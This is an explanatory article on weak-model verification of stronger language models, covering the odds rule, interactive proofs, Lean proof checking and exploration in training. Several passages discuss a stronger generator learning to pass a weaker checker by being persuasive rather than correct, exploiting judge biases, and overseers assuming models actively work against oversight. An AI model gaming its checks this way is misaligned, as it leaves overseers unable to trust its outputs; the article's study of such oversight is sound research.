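# Using a weaker AI model to check a stronger one: designs, reasoning and failure modes

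## How a weaker model checks a stronger one

Large language models make mistakes that look like good work. A common safeguard is to have a second model, the checker, examine the output of the first, the generator, before anyone relies on it. (Papers also call the generator a prover or policy, and the checker a verifier, judge or critic.) The checker may be a smaller, older or cheaper model that gets fewer answers right on the same tasks. This difference in accuracy is called the capability gap. Researchers disagree about how far to trust such a check.

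In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models a school probability problem. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The generator, OpenAI's GPT-4o, noted that only one of the six primes is even, wrongly concluded that an even sum needs two odd numbers, and answered 25/36. This leaves out the case in which both people pick 2, which adds another 1/36, so the right answer is 26/36, or 13/18. The checker was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model that Zhou and colleagues take to be smaller than GPT-4o. It repeated the false step in its own explanation and accepted the answer.

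The same checker had handled the same problem well on another occasion. A much weaker generator, Llama-3.1-8B, listed the cases correctly and then added all of them together, odd sums included, to reach a probability of 1. The checker noticed the contradiction, worked out 13/18 for itself and rejected the answer. So it could solve the problem; it just didn't do so when the wrong solution hung together. (The pair is only a rough example of weak checking strong, since size is a poor measure of skill at probability, and newer models have long since overtaken both.)

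The design of the loop determines what happens after the checker's verdict. If the checker accepts an answer, the system gives it to the user. If the checker rejects it, the generator either starts again or revises its work in response to the objection. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how unreliable problem-solvers combine, models the simplest version, in which the generator keeps producing answers and the system returns the first one the checker accepts. After a fixed number of rejections, the system returns nothing. A system can also escalate a doubtful answer by sending it to a stronger and more expensive check. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), the checker gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The system accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends those in between to a strong check such as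 human inspection. In the primes case, the checker's explanation expressed no doubt, so a rule that escalates doubtful cases would probably have let 25/36 through as well.

### Why use a weaker checker

According to Zhou and colleagues, developers often choose a strong, closed frontier model as the checker because they assume that a model that solves problems better also checks them better. The most obvious reason to use a weaker checker instead is cost. Judging already takes less writing than solving. In one of their comparisons, GPT-4o produced 482 tokens (word fragments) per problem when it solved the problems itself and 193 when it judged a small model's solutions. A cheaper checker reduces the cost further, which matters when a system generates 64 candidate answers to every problem, as theirs did. Speed is another reason, especially in training, where later steps have to wait for the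 checker's verdict.

Human reviewers are expensive, and there are too few of them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) says OpenAI automated code review because coding systems produce more code than humans can read thoroughly. In a presentation of the same name, Trębacz (2025) explained that the reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's internal code, and that the reviewer and generator are both part of the same Codex model. The reviewer is therefore not a weaker model. Outside the AI laboratories, the practice is more casual. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey of British business leaders by the research firm GWI. About 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading, yet some were still using one AI to check another.

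Another reason to use a weaker checker is trust. In a post on the forum LessWrong about supervising models more capable than their overseers, Ansh proposes testing any oversight scheme on the assumption that the most capable models are actively working against it. Under that assumption, developers would hesitate to rely on one such model to check another, and might prefer an older or simpler model that is less accurate but also less able to deceive. Developers may also have no choice, because if their newest model is the best there is, every available checker, human or machine, is weaker in some respects.

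### Four ways to check an answer

The simplest check is to judge the proposal by reading it, looking for mistakes and giving a verdict, as Qwen2.5-72B did with the primes. Some checkers, including most reward models, return only a score, with no explanation. Developers train reward models to predict which answers people prefer.

The checker can also solve the problem itself and compare results. Zhou and colleagues tried this too, telling the model to write its own solution before looking for faults in the other one. This would have caught the wrong answer of 25/36, provided the checker reached 13/18 as it had before. The drawback is that a checker that makes its own mistakes can reject correct work. In a problem about swapping coloured balls between two bags, a small Qwen model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, this time the checker, got 1/5 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o made a solving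 mistake of this sort in 39.1% of its wrongful rejections on hard problems. It had only been asked to judge in those cases, so judging and solving are not clearly separate in practice.

Testing a proposed rule on cases is easier for the checker because it doesn't have to follow the argument. GPT-4o's solution relies on the rule that the sum is even only when both numbers are odd. A checker can test this by trying pairs of numbers, and 2 + 2 refutes it. The difficulty is finding that pair, since it is the only one of the 36 that refutes the rule. A checker that draws pairs at random needs about 25 draws for an even chance of finding it, while one that works through the whole list is certain to find it. Software tests also check cases in this way. Hazy Research's *Weaver* (2025) is a method for combining many weak checkers, including unit tests (small automatic trials of a piece of code), reward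 models, chat models acting as judges, and specialised critics for mathematics and code.

Finally, the checker can write a critique that names the flaw, such as "this leaves out the case where both pick 2". Unlike a bare "incorrect", a critique can be confirmed by a person in seconds, even if they would not have spotted the flaw themselves, and the generator can use it to revise.

Any of these can be used to check each output before it reaches the user, or to provide a training signal for the generator. A mistaken acceptance in the first use lets one wrong answer through, whereas in training it rewards the error and so leads the generator to produce more answers of the same kind. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), the paper behind Weaver, describes both uses, as well as the use of verification to select training data. A checker that is good enough for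 checking outputs may not be good enough for training, because the generator is trained against the same checker repeatedly and adapts to it.

### Acceptance rates and the odds rule

A checker's true acceptance rate is the share of correct proposals it accepts, and its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong proposals it accepts. Judging a checker requires both rates, because one that accepts everything has a perfect true acceptance rate.

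Aksu calls the true acceptance rate the checker's completeness, and one minus the false acceptance rate its soundness. Both words have an older and stricter sense in the theory of interactive proofs, which studies how a limited verifier can question a powerful prover. In that sense, a check is complete if correct proposals can be made to pass it, and sound if wrong proposals rarely pass *even when the generator tries to make them pass*. A checker could accept only 5% of a generator's honest mistakes and still be unsound if some wording would get it to accept nearly any mistake.

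The two rates determine how much an acceptance is worth. Write the chance that an answer is right as odds, so that 80% becomes 4 to 1. Then

odds after acceptance = odds before × (true acceptance rate ÷ false acceptance rate)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an accepted answer is right equal the odds before checking multiplied by the ratio of the checker's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. If a generator is right 80% of the time, the odds before checking are 4 to 1. If the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the ratio is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. The odds after acceptance are then 9 to 1, so 90% of accepted answers are right.

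Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 answers, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. The checker accepts 720 of the right ones and 80 of the wrong ones. The error rate falls from 20% among all answers to 10% among accepted ones, but the checker rejects 200 answers, 80 of which were correct.

Having the generator retry those 200 problems works if each new attempt has the same 80% chance of success. But suppose the generator always fails on the same fifth of problems, and the checker's verdict on the same answer varies from one reading to the next. With unlimited retries, the checker will eventually accept a wrong answer to every one of those problems, and accuracy will fall back to 80%. A cap on retries therefore protects accuracy as well as saving money.

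Real checkers have widely different multipliers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of findings on checkers used as training rewards, includes a language model that wrongly accepted 33.6% and wrongly rejected 16.2% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. If those figures are shares of the wrong and correct answers respectively, its multiplier is about 2.5, close to the invented example. The paper also includes AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics that rejects 39.2% of correct answers but accepts only 2.0% of wrong ones, giving a multiplier of about 30. With a generator that is right 80% of the time, about 91% of the answers accepted by the first checker would be right, compared with about 99% for the second. Balanced accuracy, a popular summary figure that averages the rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection, nearly hides this difference because it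 is 75% for the first checker and 79% for the second. When a wrong answer does more damage than a missing one, the false acceptance rate is the more useful figure.

The 99% may not hold in practice, because the wrong answers in the AceMath test were correct answers that researchers had corrupted. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, argues that the false acceptance rate must be measured on the generator's own mistakes, since a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and poor at catching the errors its generator tends to make. The primes problem is a small example, in which the checker saw two wrong answers to one question and rejected only the clumsy one. For a single check, the odds rule is exact if the rates come from the right population, but it can be badly off if they come from another model's mistakes.

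The rule doesn't depend on how well the checker can solve problems itself. A model that could never have produced the answer may still accept right answers much more often than wrong ones, in which case its acceptance is useful evidence that an answer is right.

### Weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong training also pairs a weak model with a strong one, but the weak model labels examples for the strong model to learn from instead of checking its answers. The weaker model is therefore called the "teacher", whereas some papers on checking use that word for the stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), using the weak model to stand in for humans who will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model ends up no better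 than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% with a training term that reinforced its own confident predictions. Recovery was usually only about 10% when the task was to predict human preferences between chatbot answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine Claude agents to look for better methods on a pair of small open models. The agents reached 0.97 on a chat-preference task, against 0.23 for two human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method brought no statistically significant improvement when tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training. These studies test how much a strong model can learn from flawed labels, not whether a weak model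 can tell a strong model's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Three views of the weaker check

One view is that a weaker model can check a stronger one because checking an answer is easier than producing it. A checker can be much less capable than the generator and still recognise a good answer. Formal proofs are the clearest case, since a simple program can verify them line by line. A second view is that a weaker model will find things the stronger one missed if it tries more varied answers, methods and test cases. The opposing view is that a stronger model learns to pass a weaker model's check by being right where that is easy and persuasive where it isn't.

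The views differ mostly on the false acceptance rate in the odds rule. The first two require it to be low on the generator's own mistakes, either because errors are easy to recognise or because enough searching finds them. On the third view, the generator can push the rate up, so a rate measured today can't be used to predict the rate after another round of training. Much depends on whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes, since their agreement is weak evidence if they do. It also depends on whether checkers keep pace as generators improve, and on how far a better procedure, such as one with escalation, can make up for a checker that doesn't.

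## The view that checking is easier than producing

People who expect a weaker checker to work usually start from problems whose answers are hard to find but quick to confirm. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding the smaller one, 83, by dividing by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The gap widens fast as the numbers grow. No published method can factor a 600-digit product of two large random primes in a realistic time on today's computers, but a phone can multiply the factors in a fraction of a second.

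The checker doesn't need to be good at factoring. Even if the generator is far more capable and is trying to cheat, a wrong pair of factors will still give the wrong product. The false acceptance rate is zero, so by the odds rule an accepted answer is correct however unreliable the generator is. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, calls this "asymmetry of verification" in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, and defines it as the idea that "some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve". His examples include sudoku puzzles and the code for a site like Instagram, which takes a team years to write but which anyone can test by using the site.

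### Testing a stronger prover with random questions

A proposed factorization needs no separate evidence, because multiplying the factors is enough to check it. Many true claims have no short evidence that can be checked like this. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, make it possible to check some such claims by having the verifier choose its questions at random.

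A standard illustration has a colour-blind person holding two balls that look identical to them. A friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person can test the claim without ever seeing the difference:

1. They show the friend the balls, one in each hand.
2. They put both hands behind their back and toss a coin, swapping the balls on heads and leaving them alone on tails.
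3. They show the balls again and ask whether they swapped them.

If the colours really differ, the friend always answers correctly. If the balls are identical, the friend has nothing to go on and is right half the time. One correct answer therefore proves little, but the chance of a false claim surviving halves with every round:

chance of being fooled after k rounds = (1/2)ᵏ

After 10 rounds that chance is 1 in 1,024, and after 20 it is about one in a million. A cleverer friend does no better, because nothing the friend can see depends on the coin. The test is therefore sound in the strict sense, even though the verifier cannot perceive the fact being checked. Adi Shamir later proved that a verifier with modest computing time can use this method to check any claim that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation would take. ("Modest" means growing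 no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.) One such claim is that a particular player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

The doubt shrinks faster when a larger share of the possible questions would expose a false claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply the theory to a person questioning a language model. One of their examples is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 200 requirements and breaks one of them, checking one requirement at random finds the conflict 1 time in 200. A hundred independent checks of this kind would miss it about 61% of the time, so the organiser would do better to go through the whole list.

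They also mention a much more powerful test, by Rūsiņš Freivalds, for the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). To check that A × B = C, the verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. If C contains even one wrong entry, the two results differ at least half the time. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, multiplying A by B with the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. One random test takes about three million, so 20 tests take about 60 million and leave a chance of about one in a million of accepting a wrong product. The primes problem was more like the schedule, since only one pair of numbers out of 36 exposed GPT-4o's false rule.

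The classical theory also assumes that the verifier carries out its checks perfectly, an assumption that Zhang and colleagues drop. Their protocol rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, so every extra round also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If the verifier errs on 2% of its checks, 20 rounds would reject a true claim about a third of the time.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second language model acted as the verifier on two sets of very hard exam questions. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. This result is much weaker than the theory might suggest, because the theoretical guarantee needs a known limit on how often a false claim passes a check, whatever the prover does. For matrices, the algebra provides that limit. Nothing comparable exists for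 a language model that reads an argument and gives an opinion, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a prover could exploit the model's biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Interactive proofs are good evidence that a weak verifier can run a well-designed test on a strong prover, but they give little reason to trust a weak model's general impression.

### Formal proof

Formal proof is an extreme case of this asymmetry. Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof includes every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and that software usually does the checking. Lean is the system that mathematicians use most. In Lean, a theorem is a type, in the programming sense that "number" and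 "list" are types, and a proof is an expression of that type. A small program called the kernel checks that the expression has the right type, much as a compiler checks that nobody has passed a word to a function that takes a number.

The kernel has no mathematical insight, so it couldn't suggest a proof or tell an important theorem from a dull one. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, treats this as an advantage in his slides, *Lean*: "You only need to trust the small kernel." The people and AI systems that search for the proof don't have to be trusted, however complicated or unreliable they are. *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of slides from the automated theorem proving project TPTP, makes the same point with the line "A weak trusted system is more trusted", since such a system approves only small steps.

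In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in one day, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture, roughly, as the claim that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is enough. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years, and she found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". So the kernel had certified the proof before one of the leading experts could follow it. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) soon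 reported a larger case. Levent Alpöge had announced that day that Anthropic's models had produced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean.

The generator has to do the extra work that makes this kind of checking possible. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and came to 13 million lines. Formal checking was always possible in principle, but writing the proofs was too laborious for most purposes until AI could do it. Checking can also take a lot of computing power. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, that he ran out of memory trying to compile the Fermat proof on his own machine. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him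 one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### What Lean leaves unchecked

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the one people meant. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this gap specification risk. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false in Lean because its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

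That slip would do no harm, because nobody could then prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so Lean would accept a one-line proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice the mistake.

Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard estimates that the meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

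In other cases, the Lean code proves a theorem, but not the one in the paper's title. The post on Xena reports that, of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said it did. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

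A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying prose proof is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two for OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow and found that the formal proof didn't correspond to the written one. A system that translates a prose proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so a theorem can be true even when the published argument has a gap.

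Finally, the kernel is itself a program. In July 2026 a bug let a false proof past it, and the proof also got past a second, separately written kernel, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes the repairs, which let users recheck a proof with several kernels. One of these has a formal proof of its own consistency and checks Lean's entire mathematical library, 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

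Checking a proof is still easier than producing one. With Lean, a person has to trust only the statement, its definitions and a kernel that many people have examined, rather than millions of lines of proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is a single line. The advantage is smaller when the definitions run to thousands of lines, and it disappears if nobody reads them.

### Small verifiers for school mathematics

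The first experimental support for this view from language models came from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021). In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, they wrote that verification is "a simpler task than generation in general" and tested the idea on 8,500 school maths problems, each taking two to eight steps to solve. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a generator, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved results about as much as they would have expected from making the generator 30 times bigger.

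"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" separately varied the sizes of the generator, which writes solutions, and the verifier, which scores them. It used versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. This is probably the earliest direct evidence for pairing a strong generator with a weaker checker. But a larger generator writes more correct solutions to begin with, so the comparison shows that size matters more in the generator than in the verifier, not that a small verifier judges as well as a large one. The verifier also had an easier job than most checkers. It had trained on thousands of marked solutions from the generator whose work it was scoring, and it only had to rank a right answer first out of 100. A checker that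 sees a single answer has to decide whether it is good enough to use, which a ranking doesn't settle.

Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the small verifiers had learned "relatively coarse heuristics" for telling one generator's good solutions from its bad ones, rather than how to check the reasoning thoroughly. Another of their results fits this. With a verifier of 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose as the generator produced more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly, which are more likely to turn up in a wider search. Checking proposed factors of 8,051 by multiplying them doesn't have this weakness, because a wrong pair never gives 8,051, however many pairs are tried.

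### Wei's claim about what AI will learn

Wei draws a prediction from the asymmetry. The easier a task is to verify, he argues, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He counts a task as easy to verify if:

- people agree on what a right answer is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many answers can go through the check at once;
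- the verdict closely tracks real quality;
- the check can rank answers as well as pass or fail them.

The fourth condition means a high true acceptance rate and a low false acceptance rate. The last condition matters mostly for training, since a model learns faster from feedback that an attempt is better than earlier ones than from a long run of failures.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 fit the prediction well, though the word "eventually" makes it hard to refute. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model produced its 372 results from about 4,000 major open problems, so the prediction has not yet come true for most of them. The prediction is also about what AI can learn to produce, so it bears on weaker checkers only indirectly, by identifying tasks where a check that takes few resources would be worth having.

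Wei notes that some tasks lack this asymmetry. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. He also notes that people can create the asymmetry in advance. A competition problem is easy to mark once someone has prepared an answer key, and code is easier to check once someone has written thorough tests. But whoever prepares an answer key has to solve the problem first. This is practical for training, where one key can be used to check millions of attempts, but it doesn't help a user whose question nobody has answered yet.

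### When the checker needs to know the answer

The main objection to the view starts from questions whose answers have no working to inspect. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia can't tell whether "Sydney" is right by studying the word, so checking the answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that a language model's ability to grade a response was closely tied to its ability to answer the question itself. They had people mark more than 1,200 chatbot responses as correct or incorrect, then compared those marks with the verdicts of models acting as judges. Some of the questions came from existing collections and others from a new, harder set. A judge could agree well with the human markers overall and still do badly on the questions it couldn't answer.

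Averages can easily hide this, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a checker can answer 700 of 1,000 questions. On those, the generator is right 90% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. On the other 300, the generator is right 60% of the time, and the checker can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so it accepts 70% of both. The checker gives the correct verdict on 792 of the 1,000 answers. But it accepts 91 wrong answers, and 84 of them are on the 300 questions it couldn't answer. On those questions, 40% of the accepted answers are wrong, the same share as before the check.

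This is a serious problem for anyone using a weaker checker. People use a stronger generator because it can answer questions the checker can't, and the check is least useful on those questions.

Krumdick and colleagues also found that a judge graded better when they gave it a correct answer written by a person. With good reference answers, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with the human markers better than the much stronger GPT-4o did with references written by a model. So the small model could compare two answers well enough but had lacked the knowledge to grade without a good reference. The system can also supply that knowledge by requiring the generator to provide something the checker can test, such as a passage in a source it can look up, a calculation set out in steps, or code it can run.

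The reply rescues the view for some tasks and not for others. It works if the evidence can be checked without the expertise that went into finding it. A legal opinion may cite ten real cases and still misjudge which of them matters, and a checker needs to know the law to see that. The generator also chooses what evidence to show. Prover–verifier games, which reward a generator for solutions that a weaker checker can follow, have to guard against solutions that are merely convincing. "Checking is easier than producing" is therefore too broad as a general claim. It is true of many particular tasks, and whether it is true of a given one depends mostly on these properties:

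- **The answer comes with evidence.** Factors and formal proofs can be tested as they stand. A bare "Sydney" can't.
- **The evidence breaks into steps that the checker can handle.** Lean's kernel follows millions of lines because each step is tiny.
- **A wrong answer fails many of the possible tests.** Half of all random columns expose a wrong matrix product, but only one requirement in 200 may expose a bad schedule.
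- **One example is enough to settle the question.** A single crash proves that a program has a bug, whereas no number of successful runs proves that it has none. Trying out a copy of Instagram for ten minutes shows that it works and says little about whether it leaks passwords.
- **Someone can read and confirm the statement of the task.** This takes a minute for Fermat's Last Theorem and much longer for the classification of finite simple groups.
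- **Somebody has already done the hard part,** by writing an answer key, a reference answer or a good set of tests.

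## The view that a weaker model which explores more finds what the stronger one missed

Another argument for weak checkers is that finding an exception to a rule may take persistence more than skill. The pair 2 + 2, for example, was enough to refute GPT-4o's rule about even sums. Programmers already rely on persistence when they test software with fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs. A fuzzer has no understanding of the code, but fuzzers often find bugs that good programmers missed.

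With language models, the design would work like this:

1. The generator states a rule that covers many cases.
2. The checker picks a case, preferably one unlike those it has already tried.
3. It works out what the rule implies for that case.
4. It compares the result with the truth, using a record, a calculation or its own knowledge.
5. If the two disagree, the generator gets the case back and revises the rule. If they agree, the checker tries another case, and accepts the rule once it has used up its budget.

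Exploration helps with step 2. It does nothing for steps 3 and 4, where a weaker model is also more likely to slip.

### A rule with three exceptions in 400 years

In the Gregorian calendar, years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 wasn't and 2100 won't be. The simpler rule "every year divisible by 4 is a leap year" is wrong for 3 of the 100 years divisible by 4 in each 400-year period.

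Suppose the checker draws years at random from those 100 and looks each one up in a reliable calendar. Each test has a 3% chance of hitting an exception, so

chance of finding an exception in k tests = 1 − 0.97ᵏ

This comes to about 50% after 23 tests and about 95% after 100. (The checker may draw the same year twice.)

The case for a weaker checker is partly about price. If a test by the strong model costs ten times as much, the money for 100 weak tests buys only 10 strong ones, which would find an exception about 26% of the time. But this comparison assumes that both models choose their tests at random. Only 4 of the 100 years are century years, and 3 of those are exceptions, so a checker that starts with century years has a 75% chance of finding an exception on its first test. A checker that sticks to familiar years may never find one, because the false rule has no exceptions between 1901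 and 2099. That range includes 2000, which is probably the first century year that comes to mind.

Without the calendar, a checker that had learned the same simplified rule as the generator would miss the error even when it tested 1900. Applying the rule would give "leap year", and the checker's own knowledge would give the same answer, so it would find no discrepancy. A million more tests would make no difference.

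Repeated testing can make up for a checker's occasional lapses, but not for a fixed false belief. Suppose the checker recognises an exception half the time. If this is because it has occasional lapses, each test has a 1.5% chance of success, and 100 tests find an exception about 78% of the time. More tests would push this towards certainty. If instead only half of all checkers know about century years, the chance of finding an exception in k tests is ½ × (1 − 0.97ᵏ), which is about 48% after 100 tests and never exceeds 50%. The value of a long search therefore depends on whether the two models' mistakes are independent.

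Extra tests also bring false alarms, as in an interactive proof with an error-prone verifier. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of years has about a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm against a correct rule in 100 tests. These errors are easy to catch here, because each objection is about a single year, which a person or a stronger model can look up before anyone discards the rule.

### What it means to explore more

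Researchers describe exploration in three main ways: by sampling temperature, entropy and pass@k. Temperature is a setting. A language model writes one token at a time, and it gives every possible next token a score. It turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

probability of a token = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens

where T is the temperature. A low temperature makes the likeliest token even likelier, and a high one gives the others more of a chance. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a checker choosing a year to test has a 90% chance of picking a recent year, a 9% chance of picking an ordinary year from further back, and a 1% chance of picking an exception such as 1900. (For simplicity, treat each choice as a single token.) At a temperature of 2 these become 70%, 22% and 7%. At 0.5, the chance of picking an exception falls to about 1 in 8,000.

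Entropy measures how spread out the choices are. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. A checker that always picks the same kind of year has an entropy of zero. The checker above has an entropy of 0.52 bits at a temperature of 1 and 1.12 bits at a temperature of 2.

Raising the temperature is a crude way to get variety, because it adds randomness to the choice of every token. If each token has a 1% chance of differing from the most likely choice, a 500-token solution has less than a 1% chance of containing no deviations. Xu, Ren and colleagues argue in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) that these deviations build up over a long solution until the later steps no longer fit the earlier ones. They prefer a model that takes a different approach and follows it consistently. The build-up matters less in the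 leap-year example, where each test is short.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the leap-year calculation, for example, pass@1 is 3%. Averaged over many problems, pass@k can be higher for a weak model than for a strong one. A strong model might always solve the same 60 problems out of 100 and never solve the others, while a weak model has a 10% chance on every problem. With one attempt each, the strong model leads by 60% to 10%. With nine attempts, the weak model is slightly ahead at 61%, and with 32 it reaches 97%, while the strong model stays at 60%.

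Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, and researchers need an answer key to tell. A weak model that produces 31 wrong answers and one right one has no obvious way to pick out the right one. This limitation is serious for someone who wants an answer, but much less serious for someone who wants a counterexample and can check it directly, for example against a calendar.

### How training can narrow a strong model's answers

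Strong models may explore too little because of reinforcement learning. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several solutions to each problem and a program scores them, usually against an answer key. Training then makes solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

A correct solution gets the same reward whether it uses a new method or repeats one already found. If the model uses some method only 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight solutions won't include it, so training can rarely reinforce it, while it can often reinforce methods that are already common. And if all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, none of them beats the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

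*Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that entropy falls sharply early in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It also cites evidence that, given enough attempts, a model from before reinforcement learning can solve more problems than the trained version. The trained model is more likely to be right on its first attempt, but it has fewer ways of reaching a correct answer.

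Researchers disagree about how generally training reduces a model's exploration. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) cites studies in which longer training expanded the range of problems a model could solve, and others in which models learned new skills by combining old ones. A strong model may explore less than it once did, but a developer would have to measure that model to find out.

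### Whether smaller models explore more

Xu and colleagues compared four sizes of the open Qwen3 models on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The larger models did better with one attempt per problem. But with 32 or more attempts, the model with 4 billion parameters (4B) beat the 8B model, and with around 200 it could also beat the 14B model. The smaller models also gave more varied answers. Over 64 attempts per problem, about 58% of the 1.7B model's final answers were distinct, compared with 48% for the 14B model.

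The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that gets more problems wrong will usually give more distinct answers, most of them wrong. The first result is harder to dismiss, but every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model could guess some answers correctly by luck in 200 attempts.

Xu and colleagues then used small models as explorers in training. At first, a 1.7B model wrote all the solutions from which an 8B model learned. Over the first half of training, the 8B model's own solutions gradually replaced them. The 8B model ended up with 23.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 15.0% with ordinary GRPO, and 61.5% against 57.3% on a larger set of competition problems. (The AIME gain amounts to fewer than three problems, since there are only 30 in a year.)

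In their most useful experiment, a control, they filtered the small model's solutions to make them no more varied than the large model's, and the AIME score fell back to 14.7%. The gain therefore seems to have come from the variety of the solutions rather than from simply using a second model. But when the small model went on writing all the solutions, the large model stopped improving and then got worse.

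Although its training had covered only mathematics, the 8B model with a 4B explorer also scored 67.8% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, against 63.9% with ordinary GRPO. The 1.7B explorer gave more varied answers but raised the score only to 64.2%, so the most exploratory model wasn't the best explorer for this test. These small models had also learned partly from larger ones in the same family, and may have picked up some of their mistakes.

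Shen and colleagues had small models from other families, with 1 and 2 billion parameters, begin solutions that a 7B model then finished. They added these openings to a fifth of the training examples. The 7B model's entropy was higher when it continued from an unfamiliar opening than from its own. After training, it usually solved more problems than with standard methods, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. However, the small models ran at a temperature of only 0.4, to keep the quality up. The extra exploration came mostly from the large model continuing openings it wouldn't have written, rather than from exploration by the small models.

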